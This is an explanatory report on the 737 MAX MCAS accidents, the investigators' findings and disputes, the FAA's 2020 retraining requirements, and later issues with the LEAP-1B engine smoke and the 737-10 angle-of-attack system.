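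Just after takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, although the airplane was not stalling. It shook for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. A message also showed that the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed. The captain decided that his instruments were wrong, gave control to the first officer and confirmed his judgment with the standby instrument.

The off-duty pilot then warned that the airplane was diving, and the first officer said the column was heavy. The captain, who was no longer flying, noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After this happened three times, he treated it as a runaway stabilizer and turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned the trim back on a few minutes later, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned the trim off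 again for the rest of the flight.

KNKT thought the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta highly unusual. In the maintenance log, he recorded the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. In an online report to the airline, he wrote that the "STS", the Speed Trim System, was "running to the wrong direction". He had stopped MCAS but attributed its behavior to the closest function he knew.

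An engineer in Jakarta worked on the speed and altitude displays that night, using procedures that could not have found the sensor's error. The airline's safety department acknowledged the captain's online report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

### Lion Air 610: five minutes of successful corrections

The cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of the earlier problems before flight 610 left Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed again. This captain kept control himself and asked the first officer for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the opening checklist steps that pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not perform them and took nearly four minutes to find the checklist.

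| Time after takeoff | MCAS | Pilots' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1:53 | Activates for 10 seconds as the flaps finish retracting, moving the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units | The captain has the flaps extended again and trims nose-up for 5 seconds |
| 4:47 to 10:02 | Activates 21 times, for 1 to 7 seconds each, after the crew retracts the flaps | The captain repeatedly trims nose-up, returning to between 4.5 and 6.3 units |
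| 10:14 | | The first officer takes control |
| 10:20 | 8 seconds, to 3.4 units | He trims for 1 second |
| 10:35 | 3 seconds | He trims for 1 second, then 4, reaching 3.4 units |
| 10:47 | 8 seconds, to 1.3 units | He trims for 2 seconds |
| 11:03 | 4 seconds, to 0.3 units | He trims for 2 seconds |
| 11:13 | Activates again | The recording ends a second later |

Extending the flaps gave the crew almost three minutes without MCAS. The pilots then retracted the flaps without discussing it, and they probably did not know that the flaps made any difference.

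The captain then held the airplane near 5,000 feet for more than five minutes by reversing MCAS's trim inputs. He did not tell the first officer how often he had to trim. When the first officer took over, he pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but his short trim inputs reversed little of each MCAS activation. He said the airplane was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered, "it's ok".

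KNKT found weaknesses in the crew as well as in the design. The first officer's training records contained repeated remarks about aircraft handling and situational awareness, and the two pilots coordinated poorly. They also faced heavy distractions. They had reported a flight control problem but not declared an emergency, and the controller gave them eight heading changes.

### Why MCAS did not look like a runaway stabilizer

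Boeing had counted on pilots to recognize an MCAS fault as a runaway stabilizer. The checklist for a runaway stabilizer applied to uncommanded movement that "occurs continuously", but MCAS stopped by itself after at most about 10 seconds. Pilots could also interrupt it with the trim switches, after which MCAS stayed inactive for five seconds.

The captain of flight 610 therefore had a response that worked every time. His success also made a runaway seem less likely, since a faulty motor would normally keep running. He had no way of knowing that each correction reset MCAS and allowed it to start again. The FAA (2022) later treated this reset as a safety problem separate from MCAS's strength and its reliance on one sensor.

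By the time MCAS first activated, the crew had spent almost two minutes with a stall warning and conflicting instruments. These suggested an airspeed problem and had already led them toward the airspeed checklist instead. But that checklist required comparing the displays in stable, trimmed flight, which the crew could not maintain. It also treated a speed difference as significant only above 20 knots, and theirs was about 15.

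An "AOA DISAGREE" message would have pointed more directly to the sensors. The approved MAX design included one, but the software showed it only on airplanes with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. A pilot used to earlier 737s could have taken the missing message as a sign that the sensors agreed. The message would also have helped the engineers who worked on the airplane between the two Lion Air flights, because its repair procedure required them to check the sensors' values.

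The pilots on both Lion Air flights pulled on the column within two or three seconds of the first MCAS activation, roughly as fast as Boeing had expected. But they were responding to the change in pitch and the heavy column, and did not consistently trim away the force as Boeing had assumed they would. KNKT also noted that the course for pilots moving to the MAX did not cover the runaway stabilizer procedure again.

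In September 2019 the NTSB compared all three flights with Boeing's assumptions and found that none of the crews had responded as expected. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, which covered the following work:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX failures for which it had assumed an immediate and correct response, considering every alert that might appear. It should change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
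- Manufacturers of other US-certified airliners should do the same, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- The FAA should develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses, with help from human-factors specialists, and require manufacturers to use them.
- It should set standards for systems that help pilots identify the most important failure among many alerts, and then require such systems.

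These recommendations would have made sense even if Boeing had described MCAS fully, because a pilot can know that a function exists and still fail to recognize it when several alarms are active.

### The bulletin and directive of November 2018

Boeing sent MAX operators a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring US airlines to add similar instructions to their flight manuals, and other regulators, including Ethiopia's, took similar action.

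Boeing's bulletin, included in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time, and that the movement could start again five seconds after pilots stopped trimming. It listed the likely symptoms, including a stick shaker on one side, disagreeing speeds and an autopilot that would not engage. Boeing said that if the nose-down movement occurred with any of these, pilots should follow the runaway checklist and leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight.

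Boeing also warned in a note that pilots might need to pull harder on the column at first, and said that electric trim "can be used" to relieve the force before they moved the cutout switches. Using the trim first proved vital, but the wording made it sound optional.

Neither document named MCAS (Fortune, 2020), but news coverage soon did, and Boeing used the name in a message to airlines on 10 November. The documents' description of the symptoms and the response would have been far more useful to the Lion Air crews than a definition of MCAS.

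But the notices required no practice. Pilots effectively received what the FAA's training scale calls Level A, which is reading material with no test at the time. Level A can be justified, for example, when forgetting the information would not affect safety. The FAA's directive, however, warned that the plane could hit the ground.

The FAA meant the directive as a temporary measure while Boeing changed the software. According to the House Transportation Committee, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The analysis assumed that 99 in 100 crews would follow the directive successfully, and the FAA allowed the airplane to keep flying.

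### Ethiopian 302: the right switches, too late in the sequence

The Ethiopian 302 accident is harder to blame on secrecy alone, because it happened after the bulletin had come out. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX. He had completed the computer-based differences course in July 2018 and his last simulator check on 1 October, before the Lion Air crash. The first officer was 25, had only 361 hours in total, and qualified on the 737 in December, after the bulletin.

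The first column below gives the time since the left angle-of-attack reading became false, just after takeoff.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left stick shaker starts, and the captain's speed and altitude displays begin to read too low |
| 0:12 to 0:39 | The captain tries to engage the autopilot three times and succeeds on the third |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects while the flaps are retracting |
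| 1:16 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds, moving the trim to 2.1 units |
| 1:30 | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds |
| 1:38 | MCAS activates again, and the captain interrupts it by trimming nose-up for 9 seconds |
| 1:54 | The crew uses the cutout switches, with the trim at 2.3 units |
| 1:59 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabilizer does not move |
| 2:37 | The overspeed warning starts |
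| 3:05 | The first officer tries to turn the trim wheel by hand and soon says that it is not working |
| 4:27 | With electric trim back on, the crew makes two short nose-up inputs and tries the autopilot |
| 4:37 | MCAS activates for 5 seconds, moving the trim to 1 unit |
| 5:00 | The recording ends, with the airplane diving at about 500 knots |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the captain agreed at once. This was much faster than on Lion Air 43, where a more experienced crew had an extra pilot to help. The notice may be the reason, but the first officer may instead have remembered the ordinary runaway procedure from his recent training. Nobody on the recording mentioned MCAS or the bulletin.

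Other evidence suggests that the crew had not fully diagnosed the problem. The stick shaker on one side and the failed attempts to engage the autopilot were both on Boeing's list of symptoms, but the pilots did not mention the left angle-of-attack vane until more than four minutes after it failed, when they looked again at a warning light.

The Ethiopian Airlines pilots also cut off the electric trim too early, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units. At that setting, they had to pull the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. US certification rules allow 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, and 10 pounds for a long time. Before the autopilot engaged, the stabilizer had been at 5.6 units and the column had needed little force. If the pilots had trimmed nose-up for longer before using the cutout switches, they would have needed much less force.

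The engines stayed near takeoff power, and the airplane passed its 340-knot limit. At high speed, air loads on a badly trimmed stabilizer make the hand wheel very hard to turn. Both pilots remarked on the speed but did not reduce power. They may have hesitated because reducing power on a 737 tends to lower the nose, which they were already struggling to hold up.

The crew went against the bulletin when they turned the electric trim back on, but understandably, because they were tiring and had been unable to trim with the hand wheel. Their attempt to engage the autopilot also fits a sensible plan, because MCAS does not operate while the autopilot is on. The autopilot did not engage, and their two short trim inputs did little to raise the nose before MCAS activated again.

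### Whether the notice reached the crew

The airplane's maintenance records listed the FAA directive as complied with on 8 November 2018, a week before Boeing delivered the airplane. This entry meant that someone had revised the flight manual, but it could not show whether the pilots who later flew the airplane had read the new pages.

Ethiopian Airlines sent the instructions to its pilots through Logipad, the software on their electronic tablets. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, objected that this method did not let the airline ensure that crews had read and correctly understood them. Regulators had not required formal training, so the airline could comply without checking what its pilots had learned.

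The crew's actions are therefore the best evidence of what they knew. They quickly used the main remedy but missed the step that would have made it work, and they later reversed the remedy. Pilots who had skimmed the notice might have acted this way, and so might pilots who had studied it carefully but never felt the forces involved.

### The dispute over the crew's performance

In April 2019 Ethiopia's transport minister said that the Ethiopian Airlines crew had "performed all the procedures repeatedly provided by the manufacturer", according to WHDH's coverage of the preliminary findings. The flight data do not support this claim, because the pilots turned the electric trim back on.

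According to the extracts from the final report in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the probable cause of the Ethiopian Airlines crash was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false reading. The contributing factors included Boeing's differences course, which did not cover MCAS, and the lack of simulator training for MCAS.

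The NTSB (2022) agreed that MCAS helped cause the accident but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine power. It also wanted the final report to say that the airline had failed to prepare its pilots to follow the November instructions. The Ethiopian investigators left the NTSB's comments out of the report, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

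The French BEA also published separate comments, which focused more on what happened before MCAS activated. According to Flightradar24's comparison of the three positions, the BEA argued that poor coordination and inadequate actions early in the flight had contributed to the accident. The captain had responded to a stall warning by trying to engage the autopilot, although the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed both called for manual flight. The airspeed procedure also called for disconnecting the autothrottle and setting a much lower power, which would have kept the speed down.

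This criticism is strong because it does not depend on MCAS. Airlines already taught these procedures, and following them would have made the later emergency easier to survive. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, complained more broadly that investigators had not fully explored why the crew failed to take effective action, and had therefore lost important safety lessons.

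The Ethiopian investigators better explained how the emergency began. A single false reading produced a stall warning, wrong displays and powerful nose-down trim within about a minute and a quarter. The NTSB itself had argued in 2019 that manufacturers should not assume crews would respond perfectly to such combinations. The American finding that proper crew action could have saved the flight is compatible with the Ethiopian finding that the design put the crew in danger.

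The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau pointed to earlier electrical faults and rejected a bird strike as the explanation, while the NTSB (2023) argued that the vane had hit an object, most likely a bird. The cause affects who was responsible for the failure, but the pilots faced the same false reading either way.

### What disclosure or practice might have changed

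The crew of Lion Air 43 landed without having had a description of MCAS. A description would probably have shortened the three minutes and 40 seconds the captain took to find the remedy, but it might have helped most after landing. If the captain had known that a false angle-of-attack reading could move the stabilizer, he would have had reason to connect the trim problem with the new sensor. If he had put this in the maintenance log, the engineer in Jakarta might have tested the sensor and kept the airplane on the ground. However, the captain might still have left it out, since he did not report the stick shaker, which the airline's rules already required him to do.

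The argument that disclosing MCAS would have helped is strongest for Lion Air 610. The captain kept the airplane under control through 21 activations after the second flap retraction, so a crew that had read a description like the one in Boeing's later bulletin would have had more than five minutes to recognize the problem and use the cutout switches. They might still have failed, because the first officer could not recall an airspeed procedure he had already studied and might have forgotten a paragraph about MCAS too. Practice would have been more reliable if it had included a false sensor reading, the other alerts and repeated trim movements.

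The Ethiopian 302 crew found the cutout switches quickly, so another written instruction to use them would probably have changed little. A clearer instruction to trim nose-up fully before using the switches might have saved them. A realistic simulator session would have been more likely to do so, because the pilots could have felt how heavy the column became and learned to control their speed before trying the manual trim wheel. But the crew also departed from the procedures for stall warnings and unreliable airspeed, which were part of ordinary 737 training, so an exercise on MCAS alone might not have been enough.

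## Retraining pilots for the 737 MAX's return to service in 2020

In November 2020 the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again after 20 months on the ground, on condition that every pilot first trained in a full flight simulator. One exercise simulated a false angle-of-attack reading during takeoff, the failure that had begun both accidents. The FAA still rated the differences between the NG and the MAX at Level B or lower, and added the simulator session as a special requirement.

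### From Level B to E*

In March 2019, the month of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA's Flight Standardization Board (FSB) had provisionally decided that pilots did not need simulator training, and that ground instruction on MCAS would be enough as long as airlines repeated it in recurrent training. Boeing was already revising MCAS after the Lion Air crash, and the board had compared the NG with a MAX running an early version of the new software. Its pilots flew stalls, recoveries from steep banks, and escapes from windshear and terrain, with MCAS working and then with MCAS failed. They found no difference in handling.

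None of the scenarios the FAA lists for those tests involved a false angle-of-attack reading. The board had compared a working MCAS with an unavailable one, but the Lion Air crews had faced an active MCAS responding to bad data.

Boeing changed the software several more times, so the FSB had to evaluate the training again. According to the FAA, Boeing proposed a one-time simulator session, taking into account that the MAX had been out of service for over a year. This gap is a good reason to retrain pilots who have not flown the airplane for a long time, but it does not explain why new MAX pilots need the session. The FAA's 2026 draft still requires the session before anyone flies the airplane.

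The differences tables now have a row for MCAS, which Boeing's Mark Forkner had asked the FAA in 2017 to leave out. The FAA assigned MCAS Level B for training and checking, and recorded that it changed neither flight characteristics nor procedures. Changes to two warning lights also got Level B, although they did affect procedures.

The highest level in the detailed tables was still B, so the FAA listed the move from the NG to the MAX in the master table as "(E*) B/B", with a note that the asterisk drew attention to the special training. The 2026 draft shortens this to E*/B. An ordinary Level E would normally have led to a separate type rating, but the MAX stayed under the 737 rating.

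### What changed in the software

Pilots needed to know about five changes:

- MCAS no longer acts on an angle-of-attack reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It moves the stabilizer nose-down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and a pilot who uses the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It stops while pilots can still control the airplane's pitch with the column alone.
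- The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and shut down erroneous ones.
- The "AOA DISAGREE" message now works on every MAX.

Boeing's original safety assessment relied on the crew carrying out a checklist quickly after a stabilizer failure, and the FAA wanted safe flight to no longer depend on that speed. But a faulty angle-of-attack vane can still set off the stick shaker and make one pilot's speed and altitude displays wrong, so pilots still had to learn to handle the confusion that came before MCAS activated on the accident flights.

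### Tests with airline crews

Boeing tested the new software on four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, in an engineering simulator. Observers from Canada and the European Union attended. Nobody told the crews what to do, because the purpose was to see whether ordinary pilots responded as Boeing had assumed. The seven scenarios included an angle-of-attack error of 40 degrees, a vane that broke off during takeoff, and an error just small enough for MCAS to keep using the sensor.

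Each of the four crews flew at least four of the seven scenarios. If they flew only four each, there were 16 runs, or just over two per scenario, and so small a test could easily miss a problem that affects few pilots. The crews worked for airlines that flew the MAX and had surely heard about MCAS, so they were probably more alert to a trim problem than the accident crews had been.

A separate evaluation of the training ended at London's Gatwick Airport on 22 September 2020. Regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried Boeing's differences course and its return-to-service training, and the regulators found both acceptable.

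The FAA's account of this evaluation does not include the number of pilots or list any exercise that regulators added or removed as a result. The FSB has no records of the pilots' experience, so it is hard to tell how demanding the Gatwick tests were. The FAA published its proposed requirements for comment on 6 October and issued the final version on 18 November.

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) provides better evidence that outside reviewers changed the material. The board consisted of FAA specialists who had not worked on the original certification, along with experts from NASA, the Air Force and a government transportation research center. After its review, Boeing revised the computer course and added the "AOA DISAGREE" message to the signs of unreliable airspeed in the pilots' quick reference handbook.

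The FAA's board left some questions open, including whether the checklist for inoperative stabilizer trim should include a step to disconnect the autothrottle. On Ethiopian 302, the engines had stayed near takeoff power while the pilots struggled with the trim wheel, so this step could matter a great deal. The board left it for Boeing to consider after the MAX returned to service.

Regulators also disagreed about the stick shaker, which had continued throughout Lion Air 43. Some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this with six of its own pilots in 42 simulator test cases. They could not reach the breaker with their belts properly fastened, or without diverting too much attention from flying. One pilot had to leave his seat, and pulling the wrong breaker created new hazards.

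The FAA kept the step out of its checklist but acknowledged that procedures often vary between countries. Pilots who follow the FAA's checklist therefore have to fly with the shaker running, unless their airplane has a later angle-of-attack system with switches that silence the shaker.

### Ground training in Appendix 7

The FAA set out the special training in Appendix 7 of its 2020 report on the 737. On the ground, pilots study seven checklists:

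- Runaway Stabilizer
- Speed Trim Fail
- Stabilizer Out of Trim
- Stabilizer Trim Inoperative
- Airspeed Unreliable
- Altitude Disagree
- AOA Disagree

Pilots also take a computer course on six topics. The appendix does not give a reason for each topic, but most cover something that the accident crews did not know or that the redesign changed.

| Topic | What pilots learn | Likely misunderstanding it corrects |
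|---|---|---|
| MCAS | What it does, when it operates, erroneous trim commands, and how the cockpit shows that it has failed | Speed Trim is the only function that moves the stabilizer while a pilot flies by hand |
| Autopilot and flight director | The autopilot can disconnect by itself, and the flight director can disappear for a time | The autopilot will stay on during a false stall warning |
| "STAB OUT OF TRIM" light | It follows different logic on the ground and in flight | The light works as it did on the NG |
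| "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light | Its function and its revised checklist | The light has nothing to do with MCAS |
| Manual trim | Techniques for turning the wheel, and the effects of speed and air loads | The wheel is as easy to turn at high speed as at low speed |
| Unreliable airspeed | How to recognize it, which pitch and thrust to set from memory, and how to find a reliable reading | The crew must identify the fault before setting a safe pitch and thrust |

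### The five simulator exercises

Pilots then fly five exercises. The last column is again an inference from the accidents and the redesign.

| Exercise | Who must fly it | Simulator | Likely misunderstanding it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS trims nose-down in or near a stall, then nose-up during the recovery | Each pilot | MAX | Any stabilizer movement the pilot did not command is a fault |
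| The stabilizer runs away and the pilot has to trim by hand | Each pilot | MAX or NG | The cutout switches come first, and pulling back on the column always stops the stabilizer |
| The pilot trims by hand during an approach, an abandoned landing and a level-off | Each pilot | MAX or NG | Manual trim is only for steady flight |
| The computers detect and stop an erroneous trim command, and the flight continues to a landing | Either pilot | MAX | Only the pilots can stop a faulty trim command |
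| The angle-of-attack reading becomes falsely high during takeoff, and the crew later abandons a landing with the fault still present | Either pilot | MAX | The stick shaker and the conflicting displays are separate problems |

The runaway stabilizer exercise corrects the most important weakness in Boeing's November 2018 bulletin, which made it sound optional to use the electric trim before the cutout switches. The FAA now requires instructors to emphasize that pilots need to try the electric trim first.

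The exercise with the false reading most closely resembles the accidents, but only one pilot in each pair has to fly it. Although the other can learn a lot from running the checklists and watching the displays, either pilot may need the flying skill. On Lion Air 610, the captain handed control to the first officer about a minute before the recording ended.

Asiana's 777 instructors had shown the captain involved in the crash an automatic protection working, but not the case in which it doesn't work. The MCAS demonstration alone could have the same weakness, because it shows MCAS working correctly. Appendix 7 also covers erroneous trim commands, in the computer course and the fourth exercise, which reduces this risk.

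### Moving back to the NG and staying current

A pilot who moves from the MAX to the NG needs only B/B. The NG has no MCAS and none of the new software, so most of the training in Appendix 7 does not apply to it. Pilots had to meet E* to fly the MAX, even if they had flown it before the grounding.

After the initial E* training, Level B is enough to stay current on the differences between the two generations, according to the FAA's 2026 draft. The draft gives no reason, but this is consistent with the FAA's view that the one-time session did not change the underlying level. The practical skills also come back in ordinary recurrent training, where pilots must do the following at least once every 36 months:

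- use electric and manual stabilizer trim, including manual trim during an approach and an abandoned landing
- respond to a runaway stabilizer
- handle unreliable airspeed caused by a falsely high angle-of-attack reading

These items correspond to the second, third and fifth exercises. The FAA also applies the unreliable-airspeed item to NG pilots, and the trim and runaway items to 737 pilots generally, so many pilots who never fly the MAX now practice for the kind of emergency its crews faced. Pilots do not have to repeat the MCAS demonstration or the computers' cross-check in the simulator, but airlines must cover MCAS again in recurrent ground training. Either pilot may fly the unreliable-airspeed exercise, so a pilot could go much longer than three years without practicing it at the controls.

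### Whether the training was enough

Appendix 7 sets no minimum number of hours, although the FAA sets one for Classic pilots who move to an NG with the newer displays. The required check after the MAX course is only Level B, so the FAA does not require a flight check on the exercises.

A critic could also suspect that the shortage of MAX simulators in early 2020 influenced the course. The FAA allowed NG simulators for two exercises and required only one pilot in each pair to fly two others, which reduced crews' time in MAX simulators. The FAA does not give this as a reason, and using NG simulators has a good technical basis, because pilots of both generations trim by hand with a wheel. The other three exercises still required a MAX simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

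The FAA's main answer to such doubts is the redesign. It concluded that no failure of the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, now requires exceptional skill or an immediate response. It also advised other countries to treat the training as a "minimum starting point". The redesign is a strong answer for MCAS but a weaker one for the false stall warning and conflicting displays, because crews still have to sort those out themselves.

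The FAA said that its review did not address whether the effectiveness of pilot training was a factor in the accidents. Its advisory board left open the possibility of a broader study of the training airline pilots need to become and stay proficient, and wanted the FAA to involve the International Civil Aviation Organization and other countries' regulators.

### The multinational review

The FAA had also asked other regulators to examine how it originally certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, acting chairman of the NTSB during the Asiana investigation, led the review, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union.

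The reviewers made 12 recommendations, and several dealt with weaknesses in how the FAA had set the training:

- The FAA should receive all the system differences between related aircraft, so that it can judge their effect on crews.
- It should require a documented process for deciding what goes into the flight manual, the crew operating manual and the training manual.
- It should make sure that airlines' programs teach crews to handle an airplane that is badly out of trim.
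- It should evaluate each change as part of the whole aircraft, including its crew.

A documented process would have made it harder to remove MCAS from the manual through an exchange of emails. Someone would have had to record the reason for removing it, and others could have checked that reason against the 2016 redesign of MCAS.

The FAA replied that it had already applied much of this to the revised MAX. It said it had not delegated to Boeing any decisions on whether the changes met the rules, and that its certification and training staff had examined the manuals together. But it said that changing its general policies would take more research and coordination with other authorities, and as of November 2020 it had done more to correct the MAX's training than to change how it would handle future airplanes.

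### The 2020 act and its implementation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA finalized the MAX training requirements. The act came too late to affect Appendix 7, but it led to changes in how the FAA evaluates later aircraft.

The FAA did not update the FSB's guidance until September 2025, when it issued Advisory Circular 120-53C. The circular only recommends that manufacturers disclose automation and justify their assumptions about pilots, whereas Congress's limit on delegating safety-critical certification work is binding.

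The circular's change in who flies the tests already shows in the FSB's evaluations. According to the FAA's 2026 draft, all six pilots in the April 2024 evaluation of training for a head-worn display on the 737 NG came from the FAA, while most of the pilots who evaluated the 737-10 in 2026 came from outside the agency. The comparison is imperfect because the display was optional equipment and the 737-10 is a new model, but the public can now see who took part, which was not possible for the Gatwick evaluation.

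## Two later 737 MAX changes and what pilots were told

The FAA focused its special MAX training on MCAS and related failures. Two other features of the airplane help show whether pilots now get better information about changes in general. One is a safety device inside the MAX's engines, which most pilots could not have known about until it filled two airplanes with smoke in 2023. The other is a new angle-of-attack system that Boeing designed in response to the crashes. It first appears on the 737-10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026.

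### The load reduction device

Every MAX uses the LEAP-1B engine from CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran. If a bird breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan can shake the engine hard enough to damage the structure around it. The engine's load reduction device, which pilots do not control, is a mechanical part that gives way at a set load and separates the fan from the rest of the engine.

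The device protects the structure but also lets oil escape. According to EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), the oil leaks into the air flowing through the engine's core, upstream of the ports that supply the air conditioning, and produces smoke on board. The cockpit gets its air mainly from the left engine and the cabin from both, so damage to the left engine can put smoke in both places, while damage to the right engine affects only the cabin.

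The smoke continues until a valve shuts off the air from the damaged engine. The valve closes automatically if the engine's core slows below a certain speed. If the engine keeps running, the pilots have to shut it down or shut off the air from it themselves.

On 5 March 2023 a bird hit the right engine of a Southwest Airlines 737-8 leaving Havana, and heavy smoke entered the cabin. The crew shut down the engine and returned, and one passenger had a minor injury in the evacuation. On 20 December a bald eagle went into the left engine of another Southwest 737-8 after it left New Orleans, and smoke filled the cockpit. According to Mexico Business News' *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26* (2025), the first officer could barely see the captain, who struggled to read the instruments. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX* (2025) explains that the smoke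 cleared quickly once the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, which closed the air valve.

### What pilots needed to know about it

Boeing had not described the device in any pilot manual. In 2024 the Seattle Times obtained a memo in which FAA investigators complained about this to their superiors. According to AVweb's *Pilots In Dark About Safety System Behind Cabin Smoke Incidents*, they compared the omission to MCAS and called pilots' ignorance of the device "very concerning". The investigators wanted crews to shut off air from at least one engine during takeoff until a software fix was ready. They also suggested that the FAA make Boeing describe other such features in its manuals.

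The comparison with MCAS is fair on disclosure, but this omission was less dangerous. MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading, whereas the load reduction device worked as intended after real damage. Under Boeing's checklists, pilots were already supposed to shut down a badly damaged engine, and in New Orleans that worked. Boeing had argued that manuals should leave out details that do not help pilots, and how a fan separates from its engine could reasonably count as one.

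The smoke is different because it affects which checklist a crew should start with. The 737 has one checklist for severe engine damage and another for smoke. Pilots who begin with the smoke checklist may spend time on other possible sources while the engine keeps sending oil into the air supply.

The crew of the Boeing 737 that crashed at Kegworth in 1989 also had to deal with fumes from a damaged fan. In 2023, the 737 MAX manuals still did not clearly explain the link between fan damage and fumes.

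### Notices to pilots and the delayed software fix

In 2024 Boeing changed its manuals to tell pilots to begin with the checklist for engine fire or severe damage if engine trouble and smoke appeared together. Southwest had already notified its crews after the two incidents, according to Air Freight News. In November 2024 the FAA decided that the interim guidance and a planned software change were enough. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reported that some airlines and pilot groups agreed, while others wanted faster action because the smoke would add to an emergency already under way.

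In June 2025 the NTSB warned that some 737 pilots might not be fully aware of the incidents, despite Boeing's changes. It based this on conversations with several pilots, which is weak evidence, and a pilot could know the right checklist without having heard of either flight. But the concern was reasonable because, before the Ethiopian 302 crash, the airline had sent out Boeing's instructions without checking what its pilots had learned from them.

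The board made five recommendations, which it summarizes in NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*:

- The FAA should make sure that airlines tell crews about the smoke and Boeing's new instructions. The board marked only this recommendation as urgent.
- Boeing should work with CFM to finish software that prevents or limits the smoke.
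- CFM should do the same with Boeing.
- The FAA and EASA should require airlines to install that software once it is ready.
- The FAA, EASA and China's regulator should find out whether related engines on Airbus and Comac airliners have the same problem.

The software would close the air valve sooner and give the crew less to do. The FAA agreed with the recommendations. It told FlightGlobal that it had already alerted airlines to the smoke and advised them to evaluate their procedures.

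In July 2025, EASA issued more specific, non-mandatory advice on training. It recommended that airlines tell crews which of their airplanes have the device, and that they cover the smoke in both conversion and recurrent training. In its 2026 draft report on the 737, the FAA does not include the device among the subjects that need special emphasis in pilot training, although it does require practice with single failures that set off several alerts.

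Boeing and CFM expected to have the software ready in the first quarter of 2026. Broderick, in *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix*, later reported that they were on track to deliver it that year and that the FAA planned to require it. After an inspector general criticized the FAA's handling of the problem, the agency promised that airlines would "incorporate any necessary training", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. In early December 2026 there was still no sign that the FAA had certified or required the software. Until airlines install it, crews have to remember which checklist comes first if a damaged engine keeps running.

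### The 737-10's angle-of-attack system

Boeing and the FAA knew from the start that the enhanced angle-of-attack system mattered to pilots, so they had a better chance to prepare them for it. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the 737-10 is the first airliner to go through certification under the full requirements of the 2020 act.

Even with the revised MCAS, a bad angle-of-attack reading can set off the stick shaker and distort one pilot's displays. The new system is meant to stop the bad data before it gets that far. Its software has five monitors, which compare each vane's behavior with what it should be doing at that point in the flight. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of the situations they cover:

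- As the airplane lifts off, the vane should swing briefly to a high value.
- Once the airplane has gained enough speed, the vane should read near zero.
- After a bird strike, the vane can swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

If a vane does not behave as expected, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. An "AOA FAIL" alert then appears on both pilots' main displays and shows whether the left or right vane is at fault, so the pilots do not need a long checklist to find out.

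The monitors would probably have helped on the accident flights. Lion Air's faulty sensor would not have settled near zero after takeoff, and the one on Ethiopian 302 jumped to a very high value. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the NG and MAX and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. However, this is Boeing's own analysis of past failures, and the company does not report how often the monitors would have rejected a working sensor.

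If the monitors miss a false reading, pilots can pull a switch to silence the stick shaker. Canada had insisted on a way to do this before it let the MAX return. A dedicated switch should be easier to reach than the circuit breaker that the FAA had rejected. Pilots can also silence a false overspeed warning, and a message on the main display shows which warnings they have turned off.

### The evaluation in May and June 2026

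The FSB compared the handling of the 737-10 with that of the 737-8. It also assessed the angle-of-attack system in Boeing's eCab, a simulator that does not move. The FAA lists eight pilots for the 737-10 evaluation, with the following experience, apparently in total flying hours:

| Pilots from | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,500 | 4,427 |
| Canada | 21,578 | 2,600 |
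| Ireland | 11,515 | 2,900 |
| FAA | 15,500 and 35,000 | None |

The draft does not give how much of this experience was on the 737, although it gives that figure for the pilots who tested a head-worn display in 2024. A pilot with thousands of hours on the older system would be more likely to reveal a problem with old habits than one new to the airplane. The draft also does not describe the failures pilots faced in the eCab or how well they responded.

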